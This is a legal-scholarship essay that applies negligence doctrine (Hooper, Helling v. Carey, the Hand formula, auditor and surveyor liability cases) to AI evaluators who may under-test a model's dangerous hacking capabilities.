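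Hand wrote in 1932 that a suitable radio could "now" be bought at small cost, although the issue was what a careful owner would have done in 1928. Coxe considered 1928 and found that broadcasting was neither new nor untried by then. A court judging an evaluator would need to be stricter about dates than Hand was, because an agent scaffold that is cheap and standard today may have been neither six months ago.

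### Holmes and the icy freight cars

Holmes (1903) had stated this principle before *T.J. Hooper*, writing for the US Supreme Court in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*. Behymer was a brakeman who had worked for the railway for about three months. In February 1899, a conductor ordered him onto the roofs of some freight cars to release the brakes. Everyone involved knew that the roofs were icy. The engine picked up the cars and then stopped suddenly. The jolt upset Behymer's balance, a projecting nail caught his trousers, and he fell between the cars.

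The railway wanted the trial judge to rule that its liability depended on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. Holmes thought the judge had been right to refuse. He called it one of the commonplaces of the law that usual practice may be evidence, but "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence".

Holmes agreed that people who work on freight trains must expect some bumping. But a crew can stop gently when it needs to, and a jury could find that this crew needed to because it knew a man was standing on ice. A custom that suits ordinary conditions may therefore be careless when the defendant knows of a special danger. An evaluator might sensibly follow a custom of five attempts per task until its practice runs show that the model does much better with each increase in computing effort. After that, the evaluator could not easily rely on what others do with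 models that show no such trend.

### How custom works as evidence

A defendant who followed an accepted practice may use this to show due care, and a claimant may use a departure from it to show the opposite. Either way, the jury still has to decide what was reasonable in the circumstances. *Trimarco v. Klein* (Fuchsberg, 1982) concerned a tenant who was hurt when the glass door of his bathtub shattered. He had evidence that landlords customarily used safety glass, and a jury awarded him $240,000, but an intermediate court threw out his claim. New York's highest court held that such evidence could support a finding of negligence, although it ordered a new trial because of a separate error.

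A claimant who challenges a universal practice has the harder task. In *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), another federal appeals court warned against finding, without good reason, that a whole trade had lagged. There was good reason in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), where the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a routine pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not require it at that age. This was unusual for a medical case, but the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and eye doctors already gave it routinely to older patients.

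Under *Hooper*, a jury may accept expert testimony that responsible peers had coherent reasons to stop after five attempts and still decide that a careful evaluator would have continued. For an evaluator, this is the main difference from *Bolam*.

### Epstein's critique of the facts

The legal scholar Richard Epstein (1992) went back to the trial record in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* and disputed Hand's account of the tug trade. According to Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, Epstein concluded that Hand had the facts wrong because at least 90 per cent of the tugs carried radios. William Landes and Richard Posner, who applied economics to tort law, reached the same conclusion.

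The trial judgment partly supports them. The 90 per cent figure came from Captain Powell of the tug *Menominee*, a witness for the defendants, who considered a radio part of a tug's necessary equipment. Coxe found that the use of radio was almost a universal practice, but he also noted that many of the radios were the captains' personal property. He included the *Menominee*'s, although Powell had testified that his company supplied its tugs' sets. Hand seems to have asked how many owners provided radios, while Coxe asked how many tugs had them, so both could have been right. A court could face the same difficulty with evaluators if staff at many organisations tried extra scaffolds on their own initiative but no employer required it.

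If Epstein is right, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* fell below the custom of their trade, and their owner should have lost even under a rule that made custom decisive. Hand would then not have needed his remark that a whole calling may lag. He arguably did not need it on his own version of the facts either, because he thought there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and some did not. He added that those who had thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

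The rule does not depend on the facts about the tugs. Holmes had already stated it, and Go Syfert, a case-law website, counts 381 citations of *Hooper* by 89 courts. Hemel notes that most later courts have not rejected the custom defence as flatly as Hand did, though he defends the result in *Hooper* on economic grounds. The case does lose most of its value as an example of judges correctly identifying a backward industry. A claimant who says that every evaluator tests too little could cite Hand's words, but would have trouble using his account of the facts to show that courts are good at spotting an industry-wide failure. In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, Epstein says that he still defends custom across a wide range of tort and contract settings.

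### When custom deserves trust

Landes and Posner's economic approach offers a way to decide which customs a court should trust. Posner (1993) set out the argument as a federal judge in *Rodi Yachts, Incorporated v. National Marine, Incorporated*, a case about a barge that drifted from its dock in a Chicago canal and hit another dock and two boats. He wrote that a firm that endangers its own customers will lose business or have to lower its prices, so the customs that develop where customers are the possible victims will reflect what they are willing to pay for safety. But strangers cannot bargain with the firm. Only the threat of liability makes it take their losses into account, so a custom may leave those losses out.

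The drifting barge case involved both relationships. The owners of the damaged boats were strangers to the barge company and the dock operator, and Posner thought the usual precautions might be too weak to protect such people. The barge company and the dock operator, however, were connected through their customers' contracts. By custom in their trade, the barge company tied up the barge and the dock operator inspected the ropes. Posner told the trial judge to focus on whether each had followed this custom, and not to analyse the costs and benefits of barge transport "from the ground up".

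The argument is a problem for *Hooper*, because the barge owner had hired the tugs under a towing contract and could have asked for radios or looked for a company that supplied them. Custom perhaps deserved more weight between those two parties than Hand gave it. The argument also assumes that customers understand the danger well enough to bargain over it, which a barge owner presumably did but a patient or a tenant might not.

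Most of an evaluator's possible victims are strangers. In the network test, the developer pays for the work, and the intruders' victim is another company with no say in how many attempts the evaluator makes. A second round would cost the developer $200,000 and might delay a release, while much of the benefit would go to companies that pay nothing. If many developers skip the second round, short tests will become the custom even if the victims would have paid for longer ones. On Posner's reasoning, a court should give that custom little weight when a victim sues.

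Developers have some reason to want thorough tests, because a dangerous ability that emerges after release could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits. They also know their own models well enough to recognise a weak test. But Posner trusted the barge trade's customs partly because both sides could be liable to strangers. No court has yet held an evaluator liable to a stranger, and developers' liability is also uncertain, so developers and evaluators have less reason to agree on the right amount of testing. The source of a practice also matters, because a government body such as AISI or a nonprofit such as METR is less likely to follow a paying developer's preferences, though both still depend on developers for access.

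A court could judge the same test differently if the developer sued. Suppose the developer lost business because of the break-in and claimed that the evaluator should have tested more. The developer had agreed to two weeks and five attempts, and it probably knew what a longer test would cost. A court following Posner would have good reason to compare the evaluator only with its competitors.

### Does reliance on custom penalise innovators?

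Some critics think courts still rely too much on custom. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that this reliance works as a tax on people who invent better methods and a subsidy for those who copy old ones. They imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method permanently damages the spines of 2 per cent of patients. The customary method costs the same and injures 5 per cent.

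If doctors treat 1,000 patients with each method, Jane's method will injure 20 and the old one will injure 50. But the doctors who used the old method may defeat all 50 claims by showing that they did what everyone does, while those who used Jane's may have to pay in all 20 cases. A doctor who worries about lawsuits will therefore choose the more dangerous treatment, and Jane may give up inventing.

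Parchomovsky and Stein think rules of evidence make this worse. Under one rule, a court may infer negligence from an unusual accident involving something the defendant controlled, and is more likely to do so if the defendant used an unconventional method. Under another, which many American states follow, courts exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, so Jane might struggle to get her best evidence before a jury.

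They suggest that courts could either stop giving custom any special status and compare only costs and benefits, or give innovations the same status as customs. They accept that custom makes trials more predictable and protects defendants from biased juries, but argue that these benefits can never exceed the total value of all tort suits, while the value of innovation has almost no limit. This comparison seems unfair to custom, because the relevant loss is only the innovation that the rule prevents, and they acknowledge that people produce many innovations anyway.

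*Torts v. Technology* (Henderson, 2016) contrasts tort law with other parts of American law that favour innovators, such as limited liability for shareholders and intellectual property rights. *Hooper* is a more direct reply to the charge against custom, because under Hand's rule a defendant who follows custom can still be found negligent. Once some tugs had radios, the companies that had not supplied them risked liability. The advantage that custom gives to old methods should therefore be largest where following custom is a complete defence, as it traditionally was for American doctors, and smaller elsewhere.

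Evaluators may nevertheless find it harder than Jane to defend a departure from custom. Suppose an evaluator spends its two weeks on a new automated search for effective prompts, skips the usual repeated attempts, and finds nothing. Intruders later use the model. Jane could defend her method by counting injuries, but the evaluator cannot count the abilities that either method missed, because it has no independent way to know what the model can do. Its best evidence would probably be a direct comparison in which the new search got several other models to break into networks where the usual attempts had failed. A jury could then see why a careful evaluator might prefer the new search. Without that evidence, the evaluator would have departed from custom on little more than a hunch.

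The evaluator could avoid most of this risk by running both methods. Nobody could then say it had done less than its peers, and any success with the new method would prove that the model had the ability. But running both costs more, and a small evaluator with a fixed fee may use only the old method, which would be a drawback of relying on custom.

### The network test under Hooper

Suppose first that most evaluators run a stronger second round before they report that a model cannot break into a network. The evaluator in the network test then fell below custom, as Coxe thought the tugs had, and a jury could find it negligent on that evidence. Under *Bolam* it could avoid liability by showing that a responsible minority stop after one round, but under *Hooper* the jury would only weigh that minority's support with the other evidence. A better defense would be to explain why its practice differed.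 Perhaps its peers run second rounds to make published rankings more precise, which has little to do with detecting danger, or perhaps the developer withdrew access after two weeks. Even if the lost access excused the missing round, the evaluator would probably still be at fault if its report did not mention the omission.

If practice is split, Hand's comment that the more careful operators were right and the others "too slack" would be dangerous for the evaluator. Read literally, it would let the most cautious body set the standard for everyone. Because AISI made ten attempts on its first network, anyone who made five would fall below the standard. But Hand was describing a cheap and reliable device. A round that costs $200,000 needs more justification than the fact that a well-funded government institute would have run it.

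The claimant's case is hardest if nobody runs a second round. The evaluator's conformity would then count in its favour, though less than usual because the victim is a stranger. The claimant would have to show that the whole field had lagged. The second round resembles the radios in some ways, since the better tools already existed and making fifty attempts takes no new technique.

But witnesses at the tug trial could report the Arlington forecasts that a working radio would have picked up, and both captains said what they would probably have done about them. The second round might have revealed the ability or produced fifty more failures, and nobody knows which. A jury could still find the whole field careless, but it would need some idea of how likely the round was to succeed and whether that chance was worth $200,000. Hand offered no method for judging this in *Hooper*, but fifteen years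 later, in another barge case, he proposed what is now called the Hand formula.

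## Third view: compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes (the Hand formula)

Under the third view, an evaluator is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Other evaluators' practices may help show how practical the precaution was, but they do not set the standard. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion in *Hooper*, gave this idea its best-known form in a case about a barge full of flour.

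### The sinking of the Anna C

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. A tug called the *Carroll* came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and its crew had to remove a line between the two groups of barges. Two men from the tug first adjusted the *Anna C*'s ropes carelessly, and all six barges soon drifted away. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge tipped over, lost its cargo of flour and sank.

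Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had told their crews it was leaking. But the barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. The companies responsible for the tug therefore wanted Conners, the barge's owner, to bear part of the loss.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand reviewed decisions about absent attendants going back to 1843 and found no general rule in them. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with place and time. They are the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

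B < P × L.

A storm or a crowded harbour increases the risk. Hand weighed the risk against the burden on the bargee, who must be able to go ashore at times because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that Conners should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse, because barges were constantly moving in and out of a busy wartime harbour. This bargee had no excuse and had invented a story to cover his absence. Hand left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that custom might decide it.

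### The marginal version

Hand did not blame the bargee for the drifting, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest he made about the ropes. Conners could therefore recover in full for the hole, but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. This exposes a gap in the formula as Hand wrote it, because P was the probability that the barge would break away, and the bargee could only have reduced the probability that it would sink once damaged.

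Comparing B with the whole of P × L assumes that the precaution removes the entire risk, and few precautions do. Economists therefore use a marginal version, which compares the added cost of one more precaution with the added reduction in expected loss. If the precaution lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, omitting it is negligent when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

Suppose a watchman costs $2,500 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 sinking from 3 per cent to 1 per cent (the figures are invented). The expected loss without him is $3,000, so the basic formula seems to require hiring him. But he would remove only $2,000 of that loss, so under the marginal version the owner need not hire him.

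The legal scholar Mark Grady uses the example of a dam in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (1983). Each extra foot of wall prevents less flooding than the foot below it, so at some height another foot costs more than it saves. Repeated attempts at a task also have diminishing returns. An evaluator who has watched a model fail forty-nine times will usually learn little from the fiftieth attempt.

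### Naming the untaken precaution

In Grady's account, the claimant names a specific step that the defendant should have taken, and the court considers whether that step would have cost less than the harm it would have avoided. The court does not try to work out the ideal height of the wall. The claimant must also show that the same step would have prevented the injury. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel 2007) quotes another scholar's summary of negligence law that contains the same two requirements.

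Meeting one of these requirements can make the other harder to meet. Suppose the ideal wall is 120 feet high, the owner built only 110 feet, and a flood arrives that only a wall of at least 125 feet could have held back. A claimant who complains about the missing ten feet can prove carelessness but loses on causation, because the water would have come over a 120-foot wall too. The claimant must therefore argue for a higher wall, say 126 feet, and show that the extra 16 feet would have been worth their total cost. This can succeed, because the net benefit of the first ten feet can outweigh the net loss on the last six. If the owner had built to 119 feet, the same argument would fail. The claimant therefore has more precautions to choose from when the defendant has done very little.

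The claimant in the network test faces a similar choice. More attempts with the old tools would have been cheaper, but they would have found nothing if those tools could never have revealed the ability. The stronger round, with better tools and ten times as many attempts, was more likely to reveal it, but the $200,000 cost is harder to justify. The claimant may argue for several alternatives, but cannot simply say that the evaluator should have been more thorough.

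*The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) collects cases that claimants lost because they named no precaution. In a 2001 Tennessee case, a boy cut himself in a Home Depot while his sister was rocking him on a roll of carpet. His parents could not identify what had cut him or what the store could have done about it, so the court ruled for the store without a trial. Courts make an exception for accidents that suggest negligence by their nature, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse onto a passer-by.

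The precaution must also make people safer overall. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a storm broke a power line, which fell onto a telephone wire, and the loud noise injured a woman on the telephone. She argued that the power company should have hung wire baskets under its lines to catch them. The court rejected her argument because a broken line in a basket could stay live and electrocute people in the street. Grady concludes that the real cost of a precaution is whatever people give up to have it, including other people's safety. A stronger hacking test could endanger outsiders if the evaluator failed to seal off the test network, and a court would have to include that danger in B.

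### Helling v. Carey

The most useful precedent on omitted tests is the glaucoma case from Washington State. Barbara Helling first went to her eye doctors in 1959 because she was nearsighted, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she returned repeatedly with eye trouble, which they attributed to the lenses. In October 1968 Dr Thomas Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her side vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

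Carey explained at the trial that his profession tested routinely only from the age of 40 because glaucoma affected about one in 25,000 younger people, or fewer, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of people over 40. The jury found for the doctors, but the state's Supreme Court held them negligent as a matter of law and ordered a new trial only on damages.

In *Helling v. Carey*, Justice Hunter (1974) stressed that the test was inexpensive and harmless, required no judgment, and would undoubtedly have detected the disease in time to prevent a devastating loss. He relied on *Behymer* and *Hooper* for the court's power to override a profession. He did not mention *Carroll Towing*, but he reasoned, in effect, that the burden was small and the harm avoided was great.

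Hunter's treatment of probability does not fit the formula well. He thought that the one person in 25,000 under 40 who has glaucoma was entitled to the same protection as people over 40. But by Carey's figures an older patient was at least 500 times as likely to have the disease, so testing younger people would prevent far less blindness for the same money. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 younger people to find one case, which would cost $125,000 at an invented price of $5 per test. That might well be worth paying to save someone's sight, but Hunter did not make the calculation.

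He also did not count false positives. Justice Utter noted in a separate opinion that a high reading calls for other tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma. If the pressure test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of healthy patients, another invented figure, about 1,250 people would need more tests for every case found. Utter also noted that pressure generally has to stay high for five to ten years before it does permanent damage, so doctors would not need to test at every visit, which would reduce the burden.

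Hunter also didn't say how many doctors tested younger patients even though, according to the experts, the profession didn't require it. If many did, the test was clearly practical, and the court was enforcing the better practice within a trade, as Hand did in *Hooper*. If hardly any did, the court was ordering a screening programme based on one patient's case.

Utter and two colleagues agreed that Helling should win but disliked calling the doctors careless when they had done everything their profession prescribed. He thought the court was coming close to strict liability, and he was willing to accept that openly. He believed an innocent patient should not bear a loss that a simple, harmless test could have prevented.

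The criticism about false positives matters less to an evaluator, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so. The criticism about total cost may matter more. If a court requires a second round of hacking tests on one model, the same reasoning could lead it to require second rounds for every other dangerous ability and every new model. A court that considered only the $200,000 at issue would therefore underestimate the burden.

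### Washington's response to Helling

The Washington legislature responded to *Helling* within about a year. Peizer (1975) explains in *Physicians and Surgeons* that it meant to nullify the decision. The new statute requires a patient to prove that the defendant fell short of the "skill, care and learning possessed by other persons in the same profession". A committee report on the original bill described its purpose as restoring the law as it stood before *Helling*. Peizer defended the traditional deference to doctors, arguing that they should be free to make medical judgments without fear that laymen swayed by an unfortunate result will judge them unfairly.

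But the statute refers to the skill that other doctors *possess*, and a doctor with that skill might realise that usual practice is inadequate. Peizer expected the case to keep some influence by giving lay people a larger part in setting the standard, and it does seem to have kept some. According to Ophthalmology Management's *Assessing Your Risks in Providing Medical Glaucoma Care*, a series of Washington glaucoma cases produced a "reasonably prudent practitioner" standard, which can require more than eye doctors generally do. A report by the Washington State Legislature (2005) also describes a jury instruction based on the "reasonably prudent doctor". But the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 4.24 RCW* (2023) still includes the section enacted in response to *Helling*. According to Optometric Management's *Top Triggers for Malpractice Suits*, *Helling* and one other case changed the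 standard of eye care more than the professions' own standards did.

The statute covers only hospitals and health care workers. An evaluator in Washington could not use it and would have to persuade the legislature to pass a similar one.

### The case for the formula

A court can apply the formula without deciding whether evaluators are a profession. This helps because the field is a few years old and may have neither a responsible body of peers nor a settled custom. The court needs only a proposed precaution, its cost, and an estimate of the risk it would have removed. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the American Law Institute's current general definition of negligence, which lists much the same factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions.

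The formula also gives strangers to the contract between developer and evaluator more protection than custom does. L includes a loss suffered by a company outside that contract, so a court would weigh that loss in full. The court could also find the whole field negligent if every evaluator stopped after five attempts when a second round would have cost less than the risk it removed. The claimant would not have to show that the evaluators' reasons for stopping were illogical, as they would under Bolitho.

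The marginal version would also help careful evaluators by letting them stop when the next round would cost more than the risk it is likely to remove. If an evaluator recorded this reasoning before signing its report, the record would be better evidence of care than an explanation produced for the trial.

Some scholars go further and say that courts have followed this approach all along. Grady traces the proposal to Henry Terry in 1915 and credits Posner with claiming, nearly sixty years later, that judges and juries already used the formula or could be understood to use it. Hylton (2024) argues that economic theory of this kind has explained the common law of torts.

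### Objections and replies

Hand did not claim much precision. He introduced the algebra with the words "possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief", and then decided the case by describing the harbour. If neither he nor the parties could put a number on the chance that a barge would break away, the inequality may only make an ordinary judgment about what was sensible look rigorous.

The reply is that a court needs to know only which side of the inequality is larger. Measuring Helling's eye pressure cost so little compared with the loss of her sight that rough figures might have been enough, though they would still have been useful because her disease was so rare. Grady adds that information improves after an accident. A dam owner who expects $100,000 of liability from a low wall has no reason to spend more than that to find out whether the wall is too low. Once a flood has done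 $1 million of damage, both parties have reason to spend far more on the answer. Engineers can still measure a wall after a flood, but a developer may have changed or withdrawn a model since it was tested, so Grady's point is less reassuring for AI evaluations.

Critics also point out that courts seldom do the calculation. Open Casebook's *Negligence* describes *Carroll Towing* as famous among legal scholars but usually unknown to senior practitioners. Judges normally tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, without mentioning costs and benefits. Grady notes that judges know how to give a cost-benefit instruction, because California's standard instruction on defective product designs tells jurors to consider the gravity of the danger, its likelihood and the cost of a better design.

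His explanation is that judges apply the formula themselves, as a limit on what juries can demand. In *Adams v. Bullock* (1919), a twelve-year-old boy crossing a bridge over a trolley line in Dunkirk, New York, swung an eight-foot wire that touched the live trolley wire below and burned him. A jury found the trolley company negligent, but New York's highest court overturned the verdict. The trolley wire could not be insulated and still work, and such an accident was about as likely anywhere else on the route, so the company would have had to guard the whole line against a remote danger.

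This reply defends the formula but somewhat weakens the protection it is supposed to give strangers. According to Grady, a jury may not require a precaution that costs more than it saves, but it may excuse a defendant who omitted a worthwhile one. *Carroll Towing* was an admiralty case, which a judge decides without a jury, and Grady thinks an ordinary jury could have excused the absent bargee. A jury could presumably also excuse an evaluator who omitted a worthwhile precaution.

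Grady finds that the formula works best for lasting precautions, such as a fence or a fire escape, and worst for small tasks that people must repeat constantly. Counting one surgical sponge takes almost no effort, so every surgeon who missed one would be negligent under the formula, but surgeons will sometimes make mistakes even in a well-run operating room. An evaluator who overlooks one faulty record among thousands resembles that surgeon. The decision not to run a second round, by contrast, was deliberate, so it is easier to judge by the formula.

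Some people object that nobody should put a price on serious harm to others. Some followers of Immanuel Kant reject cost-benefit analysis where lives are at stake, because it treats the victim as a means to someone else's ends. Grady answers that people put a value on life whenever they do something risky. An actuary could calculate the value a driver places on a life from the driver's usual speed, the added risk of death and the value of the time saved. When judges weigh costs and benefits, they are only checking whether such private valuations are reasonable.

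The answer is stronger for risks that people take with their own lives. A fast driver also endangers others who never agreed to the risk, and an evaluator who saves $200,000 risks almost entirely other people's property or safety. Grady cites two philosophers who try to meet this objection while keeping the comparison. Gregory Keating argues that courts should require care somewhat beyond the point where it pays for itself, and Ernest Weinrib argues that the formula is consistent with Kant. The objection has little force for a break-in that costs a company money. It would be much more serious if the evaluator had skipped a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

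A more technical problem is that the formula does not specify which precautions a court should examine. Anderson asks in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection in the Economic Analysis* why Hand considered only the cost of keeping a watchman on the barge. Someone could have designed barges that did not leak after a collision, or the other ship might have avoided the runaway barge.

The choice affects which precautions people take. In Anderson's example, a railroad could buy engines that do not throw sparks, and a farmer could leave a gap between the track and the crops. If courts always blame the railroad for its engines, the farmer has no reason to leave a gap, but if they take the engines as given, the railroad has no reason to replace them. Anderson concludes that no general theory can determine the best rule, because it depends on the facts about each type of accident.

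In the network test, the developer could have blocked the misuse and the victim could have secured its network better, perhaps for less than $200,000, and the evaluator would certainly point this out. A court could reply that each party should have taken every worthwhile precaution available to it, as Hand did when he made three companies share the loss of the *Anna C*. But it would still need to decide how far an evaluator may rely on others to take precautions.

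Others think judges should not do this balancing at all. *Rules Versus Cost-Benefit Analysis in the Common Law* (1985), an article in the *Cato Journal*, argues that courts should return to abstract rules and stop weighing economic or social interests. A fixed rule would let evaluators know the standard in advance, but it would be hard to write one for elicitation, because a rule that required fifty attempts with a particular scaffold could be obsolete within months.

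### The network test under the formula

The burden of the second round is the easiest part to estimate. It includes the $200,000, the cost of any delay to the model's release, and the other testing the evaluator's staff would have done instead. The loss is harder to estimate because the court must consider it as it looked before the break-in. It must include losses to every company that intruders might attack with the model, not just the one that sued. Past intrusions would give a rough idea of what each attack costs.

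The reduction in risk depends on whether the model had the ability, and on the same guesses that causation requires about what the second round would have shown and what the developer and the intruders would then have done. Ordinary evidence can help with some of this. The developer's response to earlier warnings would suggest how it would have responded to this one, and the abilities of similar models would give some idea of what this model could do.

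Nobody knows the second round's detection probability. Hunter had no doubt that the pressure test would have detected Helling's glaucoma, and eye doctors could check such a test against what later happened to their patients. Evaluators have no comparable record for a new scaffold on a new model. The second round would have wasted $200,000 if its detection probability was close to zero, but if detection was close to certain, even a modest risk of serious break-ins could have justified the expense.

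## How courts have judged auditors, screeners and certifiers

Accountants, ship surveyors, laboratory screeners and product testers also search for hidden faults, and courts have judged their work for about a century. Many claims failed because the defendant owed the claimant no duty, so the standard of care did not matter. An AI evaluator owes a duty to the developer that hires it. It is much less clear whether the evaluator owes one to a government that reads its report, or to a company that intruders use the model to attack.

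### Auditors and the readers of their reports

In January 1924 Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer, hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet. The accountants knew that Stern would show the certificate to lenders, and they supplied 32 numbered copies. They reported a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had written $706,843 of fictitious sales beneath a total in the ledger. A junior accountant included the figure, assuming it would be checked later, but apparently nobody checked it. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money in reliance on the certificate and lost much of it when Stern went bankrupt.

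In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals reviewed a jury's award of $187,576 to Ultramares, a lender, for negligence in an audit of the borrower, Stern. Chief Judge Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, because anyone who compared the ledger with the journal would have seen that one entry had no support. But he held that the accountants owed lenders no duty to be careful, since otherwise a single slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He distinguished an earlier case in which public weighers had certified the weight of a load of beans and given the buyer a copy of the certificate. The whole purpose of the weighing was to inform the buyer, whereas the audit was mainly for Stern's own use.

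Cardozo did allow a new trial for fraud. Accountants who certify something as true to their own knowledge, when they have no such knowledge, may be liable to lenders even if they believe it. The accountants replied that they had examined a sample of about 200 invoices. Cardozo thought sampling was probably good enough for ordinary entries, but not for a late addition that nobody had traced to any invoice. An evaluator would run a similar risk if, without looking at the records, it certified that its tools had worked throughout, but not if it reported five genuine failures.

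American courts later disagreed about who besides the client can sue a careless auditor. By 1992 at least nine states required a relationship close to a contract, as New York did. New Jersey, Wisconsin and Mississippi allowed claims, with some limits, by people whose reliance on the audit was foreseeable. The most widely supported approach came from section 552 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts. It protects people if the auditor intends the audit to guide them in a particular kind of transaction, or knows that the client intends it to.

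The California Supreme Court adopted section 552 in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), a case about the audit of Osborne Computer. Arthur Young had approved accounts that showed a profit of $69,000 for 1982, and Osborne filed for bankruptcy seven months later. The investors' expert found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and calculated that Osborne had lost over $3 million. A senior auditor had noticed $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and wanted to warn the board about weak controls, but his superiors did not warn it.

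A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence, but they lost the award on appeal. The court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to the client. People whom the auditor meant to influence can sue over a negligent misstatement in the report, but the jury had already rejected that claim. The majority thought liability to every foreseeable reader would be far out of proportion to the auditor's fault, because the client supplies the information and decides who sees the report. It added that investors can protect themselves by contract, and wider liability would probably make audits scarcer and more expensive without improving them.

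English law reached a similar position in the House of Lords' decision in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then taken it over. According to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*, Fidelity's accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when it had lost more than £400,000. The Lords took Caparo's allegations as true and still held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. Someone who makes a careless statement is liable for the resulting financial loss only if they knew who would receive it and for what specific purpose, and the recipient relied on it for that purpose. Parliament required audits so that shareholders could oversee the company, not to help them decide whether to buy more shares.

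Under either rule, an evaluator could owe a duty to a government agency if it knew the agency would use the report to decide whether to allow a release. The company in the network test cannot make this argument because it never relied on the report.

The choice of whom to protect can also change how much care is required. Cardozo warned in *Ultramares* that an auditor with a duty to investors might have to be suspicious of its own client and question explanations that would be good enough for the client's purposes. An evaluator that owed a duty to the public might similarly have to test a developer's claim that the model failed because it lacked the skill.

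### The surveyor who let a cracked ship sail

Courts are usually readier to find a duty of care when a mistake destroys property, as a ship surveyor's can, than when it causes only financial loss, as an auditor's does. But in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords rejected a claim by the owners of a lost cargo.

The *Nicholas H* was carrying lead and zinc from South America in February 1986 when cracks appeared in its hull. It anchored off Puerto Rico, where a surveyor inspected it for Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a Japanese classification society. Such societies set standards for ships and inspect them, and a ship that loses its classification can hardly get insurance. The surveyor first recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, which would have meant unloading the cargo. The shipowners objected, and he changed his mind and let the ship sail with temporary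 repairs. The new welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank within a week. The cargo was worth more than $6 million, but the law limited the shipowners' liability to about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued NKK for the rest.

Everyone agreed to assume that the surveyor had been careless and had caused the loss. Four of the five judges still held that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty. Lord Steyn explained that a duty of care, even for physical harm, requires that the harm was foreseeable, that the parties' relationship was close enough, and that imposing a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". He was willing to assume the first two conditions but found that the third was not met. Cargo owners and shipowners had long divided the risk between them under international rules, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. NKK was a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea, a job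 that governments would otherwise have to do. It carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. Lord Steyn feared that societies facing liability on that scale would become defensive and might refuse to inspect the ships that most needed it.

Lord Lloyd dissented. The cargo was on board when the surveyor made his decision, so anything that endangered the ship also endangered the cargo. He saw no evidence that NKK, the world's third-largest classification society, could not afford insurance. He also suspected that many people in shipping, worried about substandard societies, would welcome a ruling against NKK.

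METR could use much of Lord Steyn's reasoning, since it is a nonprofit doing work that governments might otherwise have to do, and fear of liability could discourage evaluators from testing the most dangerous models. Irregular, as a private firm, would have a weaker claim to this protection. The insurance point helps evaluators less than it helped NKK. The cargo owners had a contract with the shipowners and knew that it limited what they could recover. A company that suffers a break-in may have no contract with the developer, and no industry-wide agreement divides the loss between them.

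The surveyor, however, knew which cargo was at risk, while the evaluator in the network test could not have known which of thousands of companies the intruders would choose. An English court might therefore not find the evaluator and the victim close enough for a duty of care to exist.

### Services that protect strangers

American law has a more promising rule for a victim who never read the report. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to anyone who provides a service to a client and should recognise that it is necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. A careless provider may be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the victim, or if the harm resulted from the client's or the victim's reliance on the service. The Kansas Court of Appeals quoted the rule in *Roe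 v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, a case about child abuse investigations.

The client's reliance alone can be enough. Georgia's courts had disagreed about this before the Georgia Supreme Court adopted the section in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), a claim against an insurer. In the network test, the victim would therefore argue that the developer released the model because the evaluator had found nothing. Showing that the evaluation increased the risk would be harder, because the test did not change the model's capabilities. The victim would need evidence that the report replaced a better test or led the developer to drop a safeguard.

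The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle, since much of the loss from a break-in is financial. The American judgment reproduced in *Economic Harm* applies ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness injures a third party, but not when it only costs them money. A break-in that shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient might satisfy section 324A. So might an illness caused by a pathogen that a model helped make, if the evaluator had carelessly missed the model's ability to do so.

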